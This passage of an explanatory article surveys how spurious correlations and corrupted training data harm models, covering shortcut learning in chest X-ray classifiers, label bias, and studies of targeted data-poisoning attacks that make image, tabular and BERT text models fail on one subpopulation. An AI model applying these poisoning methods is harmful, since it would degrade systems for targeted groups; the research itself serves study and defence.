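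The formula suggests two remedies, random input noise and weight decay. Noise makes the cue less distinct, which lowers $S$. Weight decay also lowers $S$, because the penalty strength is added to the noise variance. Both also weaken the core feature, so $L$ rises. In the linear model, noise reduced the cue's influence in most cases but lowered accuracy both with and without the cue. Weight decay could reduce the cue's influence while improving accuracy, but only under some conditions.

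The results for neural networks were somewhat better. With a well-chosen strength, both methods lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked images from other classes, with little loss of clean accuracy, but neither removed the false link completely. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, did not help without reducing clean accuracy. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any small set of examples, offers a mathematical guarantee against learning rare cues, but Yang and colleagues note that it may reduce accuracy significantly.

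### The preference for easy features

The two-weight model treats the cue and the core feature alike, but neural networks tend to learn simple features first and may never learn the complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is simple and works except on polar bears, while shape is more complex but almost always right.

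They defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary that best separates the classes needs. If all positive examples have high values of a feature and all negative ones have low values, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four. Their artificial datasets had one simple feature and many complex ones, and each feature was enough by itself to predict the label perfectly.

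Networks used only the simple feature. Shah and colleagues tested this by shuffling one kind of feature among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect. Networks also used only the digit to classify pairs of pictures in which a handwritten 0 always appeared above a car and a handwritten 1 above a truck.

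The networks relied on the simple feature even when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was uninformative for 10 percent of examples, so it allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100 percent, and the networks still used the simple one. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors. These datasets are artificial, and in practice networks usually use a mixture of features. Waterbirds classifiers, for instance, rely on the background but still identify many birds correctly when it is misleading.

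More data can lead a model to favour the core feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to compressing the labels into as few bits as possible. The total is the bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits needed for each label because the rule is imperfect. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per label, while a rule based on the bird takes 1,100 bits and needs no extra bits. The background rule gives the smaller total for fewer than 5,000 examples, and the bird rule does for more.

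Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and the networks switched between features much as it predicted. But more data was not always better. The theory predicts that, given enough examples, a network will also learn complicated cues specific to the data's source, such as a large set of different watermarks, because these improve its predictions on similar data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which relying on a cue can lower the error on test data that share the correlation.

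The compression theory fits widespread cues better than rare ones. In the hospital example, the model already gives each marked image an 88 percent probability of pneumonia from the lungs alone. Perfect predictions for all ten would save less than 2 bits in total, which is hardly enough to describe a mark, so an ideal compressor would probably ignore it. Yet the networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments responded to one to three marked images. Gradient-based training doesn't penalize adding a cue to the rule, apart from any weight decay, so it can pick up a cue that is barely useful.

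### A few hard examples carry the correlation

Some marked examples contribute more than others. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and used its error on each image early in training to measure that image's difficulty. They then drew a line through the middle of each of 100 images from one class (2 percent of the class and 0.2 percent of the training set). They marked the 100 easiest images of the class in one version and the 100 hardest in another.

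They drew the same line on test images from another class and counted how many the new network assigned to the marked class. The network misclassified almost all of them when the line had been on the hardest training images, and almost none when it had been on the easiest. In the easy case, the network used the line for the first few passes through the data but stopped once it had learned the core features. This agrees with the two-weight model, in which an image that the model already classifies confidently barely changes the weight on the mark.

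Yang and colleagues got their figure of one to three images by marking randomly chosen images with a pattern that covered the whole picture and counting small changes in probability. In Mulchandani and Kim's experiment, a thin line on 100 easy images left the networks' answers almost unchanged, so no single number of examples is enough in general.

Developers can use this to weaken a false link. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to tell men from women in celebrity photographs. Some of the men in the photographs wore glasses but none of the women did, so the network often mistook women with glasses for men. Removing the hardest 10 percent of the photographs of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest photographs made no difference, even when 97 percent of them were gone.

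A developer may not know which images contain the cue. Mulchandani and Kim found that removing the hardest images from every class, which does not require that knowledge, also worked on both the celebrity photographs and a set of photographs in which dog sleds were often mistaken for skis. Removing them had little effect on overall accuracy.

The same approach would strengthen the false link in a dataset like Waterbirds, where most images contain the cue. The cue makes those images easy to classify, so the hardest images, which the approach removes, are mainly counterexamples such as waterbirds on land. For these datasets, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to remove hard images only from the groups that carry the cue.

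| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 74.8% | 98.1% |
| Waterbirds | Pruning with group labels | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary training | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| MultiNLI | Pruning with group labels | 75.9% | 81.1% |

On MultiNLI, this was still below the 77.7 percent listed for Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training method. Needing group labels is a serious limitation, and a developer has to know whether a cue is rare or widespread before choosing what to remove. Hard examples may also include the rare but genuine cases that are most important for training a medical model.

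### Learning rate and counterexamples

Training settings that seem unrelated to the data can change how much a network relies on a cue. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several kinds of network at different learning rates. Networks trained at higher rates relied less on cues, up to the point where training became unstable. On test data without the correlation, accuracy varied by up to about 50 points depending on the learning rate. On coloured digits, the difference was about 4 points for a simple network and 31 for a ResNet-50.

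The proposed explanation depends on counterexamples, which are training examples where the cue points to the wrong label. A network usually learns an easy cue first, so it gets the counterexamples wrong. A high learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confident in those wrong answers. The usual loss function penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the counterexamples dominate training and push the network away from the cue.

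Suppose 2.5 percent of the examples are counterexamples and the network follows the cue on every example. If its scores are all 2 or −2, the counterexamples account for about 30 percent of the total loss. If the scores grow to 6 or −6, they account for 98 percent. With a low learning rate, the network may instead memorise the counterexamples while its scores are still small, and keep using the cue for everything else.

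In most of their experiments, 2.5 to 10 percent of the training examples were counterexamples. The explanation requires counterexamples, and the experiments by Yang and colleagues had none. Without them, a higher learning rate in the two-weight model only makes the weight on the mark rise faster.

### Does it matter when the corruption occurs?

Corrupted data may be present for only part of training, for example if a developer notices a fault, repairs the data and continues training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, argued that early damage can be permanent. They compared it to cataracts in infancy, which can impair a person's sight for life even after surgery.

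In one experiment, a network trained first with all the CIFAR-10 images blurred, then for another 160 epochs (passes through the data) with sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. In another experiment, the blur lasted only 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30 and little or none when it began late in training.

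The type of damage mattered too. Turning the images upside down or swapping the labels of whole classes did no lasting harm once corrected. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment and found that the damage was largely reversible. In the original setup, the learning rate shrank by 3 percent every epoch, falling to 16 percent of its starting value after 60 epochs and about 1.4 percent after 140, so the network could make only small changes by the time it received sharp images. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value after the blur ended, the gap in accuracy almost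 disappeared.

This weakens the claim that early damage is permanent, but a shrinking learning rate is not the whole explanation. Achille and colleagues found the same effect with a constant, though low, learning rate. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, also used a constant rate, in a much simpler network with two parallel pathways. When they blocked one pathway early in training, the other learned most or all of the features and kept them after the block ended. Blocking a pathway late had little effect. The imbalance was greater in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a similar result in a network with two image inputs. If one input was blurred early in training, the network permanently made little use of it.

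Most of these experiments damaged every image, or one input for every example, so they provide little evidence about corruption confined to a group. Pawlak also tested corrupting only some CIFAR-10 classes during the early phase, and the resulting errors mostly involved those classes. With one class corrupted, the network often misclassified images of other classes as that class. With five corrupted, it confused those five with the five clean classes but did not confuse the clean classes with one another. Pawlak concludes that resetting the learning rate helps less in this case, but does not report by how much.

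Removing the corrupted examples and training further may not remove a rare cue either. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern, deleted all the marked images and trained for another 70 epochs. The spurious scores barely changed. A second method, which estimates how the network would have turned out without the deleted images, also failed. The two-weight model may explain why. Once the marked images are gone, every remaining image has $z=0$, so the weight on the mark stays the same unless weight decay or counterexamples reduce it. Retraining from scratch on the cleaned data avoids this because the network never encounters the cue.

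## How does it happen without an attacker?

Most accidental corruption comes from ordinary decisions about where to collect training data and how to label and prepare it. For example, a hospital may use one scanner for its sickest patients, or doctors may order fewer tests for one group. Such decisions can link a cue, such as the scanner used, to an answer, or make the labels less reliable for some people than for others.

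### Hospitals with different disease rates

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether pneumonia models work at hospitals that did not supply the training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH's and 1.0 percent of Indiana's.

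A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score is higher because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the patients without pneumonia came from the NIH. A model can therefore rank most pairs of patients correctly by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861. On images from Indiana, where this method doesn't help, the model scored 0.815.

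Zech and colleagues trained a separate neural network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal token that Bell and Wang mention, among other cues. But in a typical NIH image, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying it.

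The hospitals also differed in other ways, such as their patients' ages. To isolate the effect of disease rates, the researchers built five datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. They varied only how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
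| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A larger difference between the hospitals made the model look better on their own patients and worse on patients in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences between its scores could be due to chance. The gap between the last two columns was statistically significant for all four unbalanced datasets.

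The problem can occur even when a model is used only at the hospital that trained it. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 percent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent versus 32.8 percent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

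### Sick and healthy patients from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources was perfectly correlated with the disease. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) notes that many papers took their negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5. A model could do well on such data by distinguishing children from adults.

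DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this way of building a dataset. They combined 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The resulting models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

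The researchers then edited the X-rays to find out what the models were using. X-rays carry a marker labeling the left or right side of the body, and these markers looked different in the two sources. In one test, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

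Testing at another hospital would not reveal every false link. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both their combined dataset and the Spanish one, so a model could use this cue in either. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Using richer datasets, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found high accuracy on data from familiar sources and poor accuracy on data from new ones, in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and gives reliance on such cues as a major reason.

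### Chest drains and hidden stratification

Some cues appear in hospitals everywhere because they come from standard treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on the NIH's X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80 percent. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUROC of 0.87 was close to the published figure and did not show this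 gap. Patients without drains need the diagnosis most, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, and a false cue is only one possible cause of it. A model can also fail on an unlabeled subset of a class because the subset is rare, badly labeled or hard to see. For example, a model for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1 percent of all fractures, but only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones.

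Collapsed lungs without a drain might also be harder to see, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the model was using the drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a newer medical image model, MedCLIP. Among patients without a collapsed lung, MedCLIP gave a higher probability of collapse to those with a drain.

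Seven years after the original study, researchers still lack good labels for this group. Neither the NIH collection nor CheXpert records drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) used drain annotations that cover only patients with a collapsed lung, and trained a network to label everyone else. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) labeled CheXpert with a drain detector that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and excluded images with uncertain predictions. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a more accurate detector (97.1 percent) but warns that its labels may still contain errors.

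### Labels that are less reliable for some groups

Large X-ray collections often get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. Zech and colleagues trained such software for Mount Sinai on a few hundred hand-labeled reports. The software counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as possible, while the NIH's and Indiana's labels were stricter. Part of Mount Sinai's 34.2 percent pneumonia rate may therefore come from the labels, although its patients were probably sicker too. A model trained on the combined data would learn that the same cloudy lung is more likely to be labeled pneumonia if the image comes from Mount Sinai.

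Labels can also depend on what radiologists think is worth mentioning. MURA is a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal". When a radiologist rechecked the images, the "abnormal" label covered 92 percent of those with fractures but only 60 percent of those with worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that do not matter for treatment. Their model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for worn joints, though worn joints are also harder to see. The researchers consider this failure fairly harmless, because worn joints are rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

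Undertesting can do more harm. Zhu and colleagues mention that a "low-risk" flag in a medical record, which is correlated with insurance status and demographics, can lead to fewer lab tests. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who have a disease. Doctors test 80 of the sick people in one group and 40 in the other, and the records list everyone untested as healthy. The disease rates appear to be 8 and 4 percent, and a model that fits the records well will underestimate the risk more in the group that doctors test less. If doctors use the model to decide whom to test, the gap could widen in the next set of records.

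In text datasets, spurious correlations can come from the way annotators write. For MultiNLI, people received a sentence and wrote new ones that agreed with it, contradicted it or did neither. An easy way to contradict "The man is asleep" is to write "The man is not asleep", so words such as "not" and "never" became a cue for contradiction, even though a sentence can contain "not" and agree with another. Every label in such a dataset can be correct, because the cue is in the sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) described this and similar habits, and Sagawa and colleagues used negation words to define their groups on MultiNLI.

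### A model of how errors depend on each other

Errors in tables are rarely random. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns, and tried to predict which values were missing from the other entries in the same row. For 91 percent of the columns, the predictions had an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of missing values found with the share of predictions that were right, and 1 is perfect.)

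The framework describes such errors as a graph, with one node for each attribute's true value and another for its recorded value. An arrow from insurance status to recorded wage, for instance, means the chance of an error in the recorded wage depends on the person's insurance. One more node represents whether the record exists.

They give predictive policing as an example. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person has committed a crime and 0 if not, and let $Y^*$ be what the police data contain. For people in demographic group $d$ whose true value is $y$, the record is wrong with probability $p$:

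$$Y^*=\begin{cases}1-Y & \text{if } D=d,\; Y=y \text{ and } N\le p\\ Y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the person's group and $N$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose 10 percent of people in every group have committed a crime, but police miss half of the offenders in one group. The recorded crime rate for that group is then 5 percent, so a model will learn that people in that group are less likely to offend.

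In the graph, patrols come before this step. Police patrol some places and not others, depending on the area and its residents' social and cultural traits, and the data contain no records for people in places without patrols. A model's predictions about those people have to be based on records of people elsewhere. The data can therefore be wrong about one group because of missing records, false records or both.

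The researchers' software searches for the most harmful errors. It chooses which attributes the errors depend on, adjusts the thresholds and probabilities, retrains the model and keeps the patterns that lower the model's score most. In one test, the model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a data-cleaning program dealt with the missing values before training.

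| Rows with missing values | AUROC, random gaps (worst of 100 attempts) | AUROC, gaps chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Random gaps had almost no effect, while the chosen gaps made the model worse than guessing once they affected 30 percent of the rows. False labels and missing records did even more harm, pushing the AUROC below 0.6 at 15 percent of rows with every cleaning method tested on this dataset.

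People who design tests by hand can miss the worst error patterns. On a diabetes dataset, the search removed information mainly about people who had diabetes but no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. With errors in 30 percent of the rows, the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.36. Patterns that other researchers had written by hand lowered it only to 0.87. The main difference was that the search's gaps depended on the label, which was whether the person had diabetes.

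Errors in records outside a group may also harm it. Zhu and colleagues ran the search against 20 randomly chosen groups and compared it with Jagielski and colleagues' poisoning attack, which adds false labels only inside the target group. In more than 90 percent of cases, the search did over twice as much damage to the group's AUROC, mainly because it could also corrupt records outside the group. A developer who checks only the affected group's records could therefore miss the cause.

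These are worst cases, and the experiments do not show how often real errors follow such harmful patterns. The census tables show that gaps in real data are predictable, but predictable gaps are not necessarily harmful.

### Image damage that differs by class

Processing can damage one class's images more than another's, for example if the two classes were compressed with different software. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) built an extreme version of this, a benchmark called Corrupted CIFAR-10. Each of its ten classes has a usual kind of damage, such as fog, pixelation or JPEG compression, which appears in 95 to 99.5 percent of the class's training images. The rest are counterexamples. In the test data, every class appears equally often with every kind of damage.

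When 95 percent of the training images had the type of damage usual for their class, an ordinary network was right on 45.2 percent of the test images. At 99.5 percent, it was right on only 17.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) points out that blurring, compression and pixelation permanently destroy information. But a network scored 80.0 percent on the same kind of test when the damage in its training data was unrelated to the class, so most of the loss comes from the false link between damage and class, not from the poor quality of the images.

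The effect did not work in reverse. When Nam and colleagues trained a network to name the kind of damage, with the object as the cue, its accuracy was 98.3 percent, compared with 99.6 percent without the correlation. The damage was easier to recognise than the object, so the network could learn the task without relying on the object. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that networks tend to rely on simple features.

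Similar faults occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 X-ray datasets for differences in image quality. In COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images. The other three, curated by medical professionals, had no such difference.

Many real correlations are much weaker. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure a cue's strength by how much it changes the probabilities of the answers:

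$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\,P(y\mid a)\big)$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here, $P(y)$ gives the overall share of each answer, and $P(y\mid a)$ gives the shares among examples with cue $a$. The researchers then calculate the share of examples with any cue stronger than a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, this share was 100 percent in the usual benchmarks, but 8 percent in COCO, a large collection of photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 15 percent in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores known for racial bias.

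This matters because researchers use the benchmarks to develop remedies. Kuang and colleagues found that existing methods for removing false links without group labels failed on these more realistic patterns. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is a reasonable model of a dataset assembled from separate sources, as in the early COVID-19 work, but a poor model of a cue that appears in only a small part of the data, such as a skateboard.

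### Choosing a smaller training set

Developers sometimes train on a selected part of their data, called a coreset, to save computing time. The selection can strengthen or weaken a false link even if the original data stay the same. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. One common way to choose a coreset is to train a model on all the data, measure how far its prediction for each example is from the label, and keep either the easiest or the hardest examples.

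The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40 percent of the data.

| Dataset | Random examples | Easiest examples | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 43.2% | 63.0% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% |

Keeping the hardest images helped on Waterbirds, because they include many of the counterexamples, but it hurt on CelebA. On CivilComments, random selection was the best of the three rules, so no rule worked on every dataset.

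Dharmasiri and colleagues also measured how many times more common a cue is in its associated class than in the data as a whole. In one dataset of car photographs, this ratio was 1.92 for a random 10 percent of the images, 2.0 for the easiest and 1.54 for the hardest. The ratio barely changed, at 1.92 to 1.93, when they used a network not trained on the dataset's labels to select images by how typical they look.

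A weaker correlation in the selected data did not always produce a better model. When the coreset was very small, the hardest examples had the weakest correlation but often gave poor accuracy overall and for the worst group. The hardest examples can be mislabeled or very unusual, and a small coreset may contain little else. The easiest examples usually gave better average accuracy at these sizes, but worst-group accuracy stayed well below that of random selection. A developer who compared only average scores could therefore choose the coreset that leaves out most of the counterexamples.

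## Can an attacker harm one group and leave the rest intact?

Researchers have repeatedly made models fail on one group while accuracy on everyone else changed little. This works best when the group is a small part of the data and the model can distinguish its members from everyone else. Otherwise the damage tends to spread to other groups or stay small. Overall scores can hide such an attack, but a test on correctly labeled members of the group will usually reveal it.

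### Adding mislabeled members of a group

Jagielski and colleagues assumed a fairly weak attacker, who can add examples to the training data but cannot read or change the existing ones. However, the attacker has similar data from the same source and enough computing power to train a comparable model.

The researchers chose groups either by recorded attributes, such as race, sex and education, or by sorting a neural network's internal representations into 100 clusters. They took members of the chosen group from the attacker's own data, gave them all the same wrong label and added them to the training set. They added half as many, just as many or twice as many as the training set already contained from that group. They then measured the damage on group members that were in neither the training data nor the attacker's data.

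These additions are large compared with the group but small compared with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 126 mislabeled images, about 0.5 percent of the 25,000-image training set, raised the error rate on one group by 74 percentage points. On UTKFace, where the model classified face photographs as male or female, 29 images raised the error rate on one group by 50 percentage points.

Attacks on groups defined by recorded attributes, such as race and age, did less damage, but it is easier to tell whom they harmed. UCI Adult is a collection of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With twice as many mislabeled records as genuine ones, accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4 to 76.7 percent. In the face photographs, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100 to 60 percent, while an attack on white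 people aged 30 to 45 lowered accuracy for them by 15.2 points. The largest drop was exactly 40 points at all three attack strengths, so the group of older people was probably tiny and the figure is imprecise. The face model received only pixels, so it must have picked up visible signs of age and race while learning to recognise gender.

Clusters were usually easier to attack than groups defined by recorded attributes. In UCI Adult, the worst-hit cluster lost 66.7 points, while the worst-hit group defined by recorded attributes lost 25. The table gives averages for the five worst-hit clusters when the attacker added as many mislabeled examples as the cluster had genuine ones. Only the last part of the network was trained in the smaller versions of VGG-16 and the language model BERT.

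| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Small network | 83.7% | 34.3 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 80.3% | 32.7 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers trained | 86.3% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, last layer trained | 84.6% | 13.2 points | 0.3 points |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, all layers trained | 96.3% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
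| IMDB film reviews | BERT, last part trained | 88.9% | 2.9 points | −0.3 points |
| IMDB film reviews | BERT, all layers trained | 91.3% | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

The larger models were more accurate before the attack and lost more accuracy in the targeted groups. The target damage is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers selected the worst-hit groups after measuring the damage, and some will have done badly by chance. The attack also did less damage when the attacker knew less about the model. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, target damage fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points when the researchers used clusters from a different network.

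Collateral damage was typically around 1.5 points, but it affects many more people than the targeted group includes. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes 100 from the targeted group. With the VGG-16 figures for CIFAR-10, the attack would cause about 62 extra errors inside the group and 129 outside it, lowering overall accuracy by 1.9 points. The attack therefore harms people outside the group too, although each of them faces only a small extra risk.

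Targets that resemble each other are also easier to attack together. In another experiment, the researchers used Witches' Brew, an existing method that alters training images to cause errors on particular inputs. With 500 altered images, it caused errors on 13.4 percent of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, compared with 7.2 percent when all 30 were random images from one class.

### Why some groups are easier to harm

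Two groups of similar size can require very different amounts of poisoning. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied this in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, using the UCI Adult dataset and linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They defined groups by up to three attributes and attacked only the members who earned $50,000 or less. They measured an attack's difficulty as the number of added examples needed to make the model misclassify at least half the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. Of 4,338 groups, 1,602 needed no attack because the clean model already misclassified at least half of their members.

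Women in clerical jobs illustrate the variation among the other 2,736. For those recorded as "unmarried", the difficulty was 0.02, or about 310 added examples for 15,682 clean ones. For those recorded as "not in family", it was 0.07, or about 1,100. The two groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

Neither a group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the difficulty well. A much better predictor was how much a model would have to give up elsewhere in order to fail on the group. Let $L(h)$ be the loss of model $h$ on the clean training data, and $\mathrm{err}_G(h)$ its error rate on group $G$. The cost of failing on the group is then

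$$\Delta(G)=\min_{h:\ \mathrm{err}_G(h)\ge 1/2} L(h)-L(h_{\text{clean}})$$

Rose and colleagues estimated this minimum from a set of candidate models. A small value means that some model misclassifies the group but almost nothing else. Suppose the examples are dots on paper and a straight line separates two classes. If the group lies near one end of the line, tilting the line slightly is enough to misclassify it. If other members of its class surround the group, the line can't misclassify it without misclassifying them too, and training on their correct labels moves the line back. The groups that are easiest to harm are therefore also the easiest to harm without affecting the rest.

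This is difficult to turn into a list of vulnerable people. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, an attack was easier if many people with the same attributes earned more than $50,000. But groups with similar shares of high earners varied widely in how easy they were to attack. Rose and colleagues also warn that they tested only simple datasets and linear models, and that a stronger attack might change the results.

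A neural network's decision boundary can bend around a single group, so a larger network should be easier to attack. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 1,626 poisoning runs on UCI Adult, CivilComments and CelebA. They flipped the labels of existing group members instead of adding new members. When they flipped two thirds of a group's labels, the average damage to that group was 89 percent higher in the largest models than in the smallest on UCI Adult, 45 percent higher on CivilComments and 22 percent higher on CelebA.

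Jagielski and colleagues start their explanation of attacks on a single group with an idealised model that makes one decision for each group. The model gives everyone in a group the most common label among that group's training examples, so flipping more than half of those labels reverses its answer for the whole group. The researchers proved that no purely algorithmic defence can reliably protect such a model, though in their experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero. Large networks may behave more like this model because they can memorise unusual examples.

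Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. For example, the same attack on a group of 314 non-toxic comments in CivilComments that mentioned Buddhists did 2 points of damage to the smallest model, BERT Tiny, and 82 points to BERT Medium. For the largest groups, the models differed by only 1 or 2 points. The smallest groups were hard to harm, with average damage of 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

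This need not contradict the finding that size doesn't predict difficulty, because the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues scaled each attack to its target, so corrupting two thirds of a group meant about 3,700 false labels for the group of 5,541 comments and about 210 for the group of 314. Rose and colleagues counted how many examples each attack needed. A small group can still be vulnerable, since the CIFAR-10 clusters that lost over 60 points each made up only around 1 percent of the data. Those clusters were compact in the network's internal representation, whereas people who share a recorded attribute may have little else in common in a model's representation.

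None of these experiments used a network larger than VGG-16, so they provide no direct evidence about whether the trend continues in the much larger models companies now deploy.

### When the harm stays inside the group

A model cannot treat a group differently unless its inputs contain some sign of who belongs to it. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* explains this by splitting the link between an image $x$ and a label $y$ into one part for each group $a$:

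$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a P(y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

Suppose one third of the patients belong to a targeted group, and the attacker labels 60 percent of its sick patients "healthy". If the image reveals the group, the model that best fits these labels gives a clearly sick member of the group a 40 percent probability of being sick, and a clearly sick patient outside it 100 percent. If the image does not reveal the group, the model gives every clearly sick patient 80 percent, so with a threshold of 50 percent the attack changes nobody's diagnosis.

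In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a group's size and of how easily a network can tell it apart from other groups. They trained a network to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. In one group at a time, they relabeled as not dense 30 percent of the patients in the milder of two "dense" categories. Three of the groups each contained images from a different make of scanner, and a network could tell these groups apart perfectly. They also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which a network could not tell apart at all.

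Developers usually set a model's threshold on validation data, which they hold back from training and use to tune the model. The researchers chose the threshold that gave false alarms on 10 percent of validation images without dense tissue, once using correct validation labels and once using labels corrupted in the same way as the training data. The table gives the share of truly dense cases in the corrupted group that the model found.

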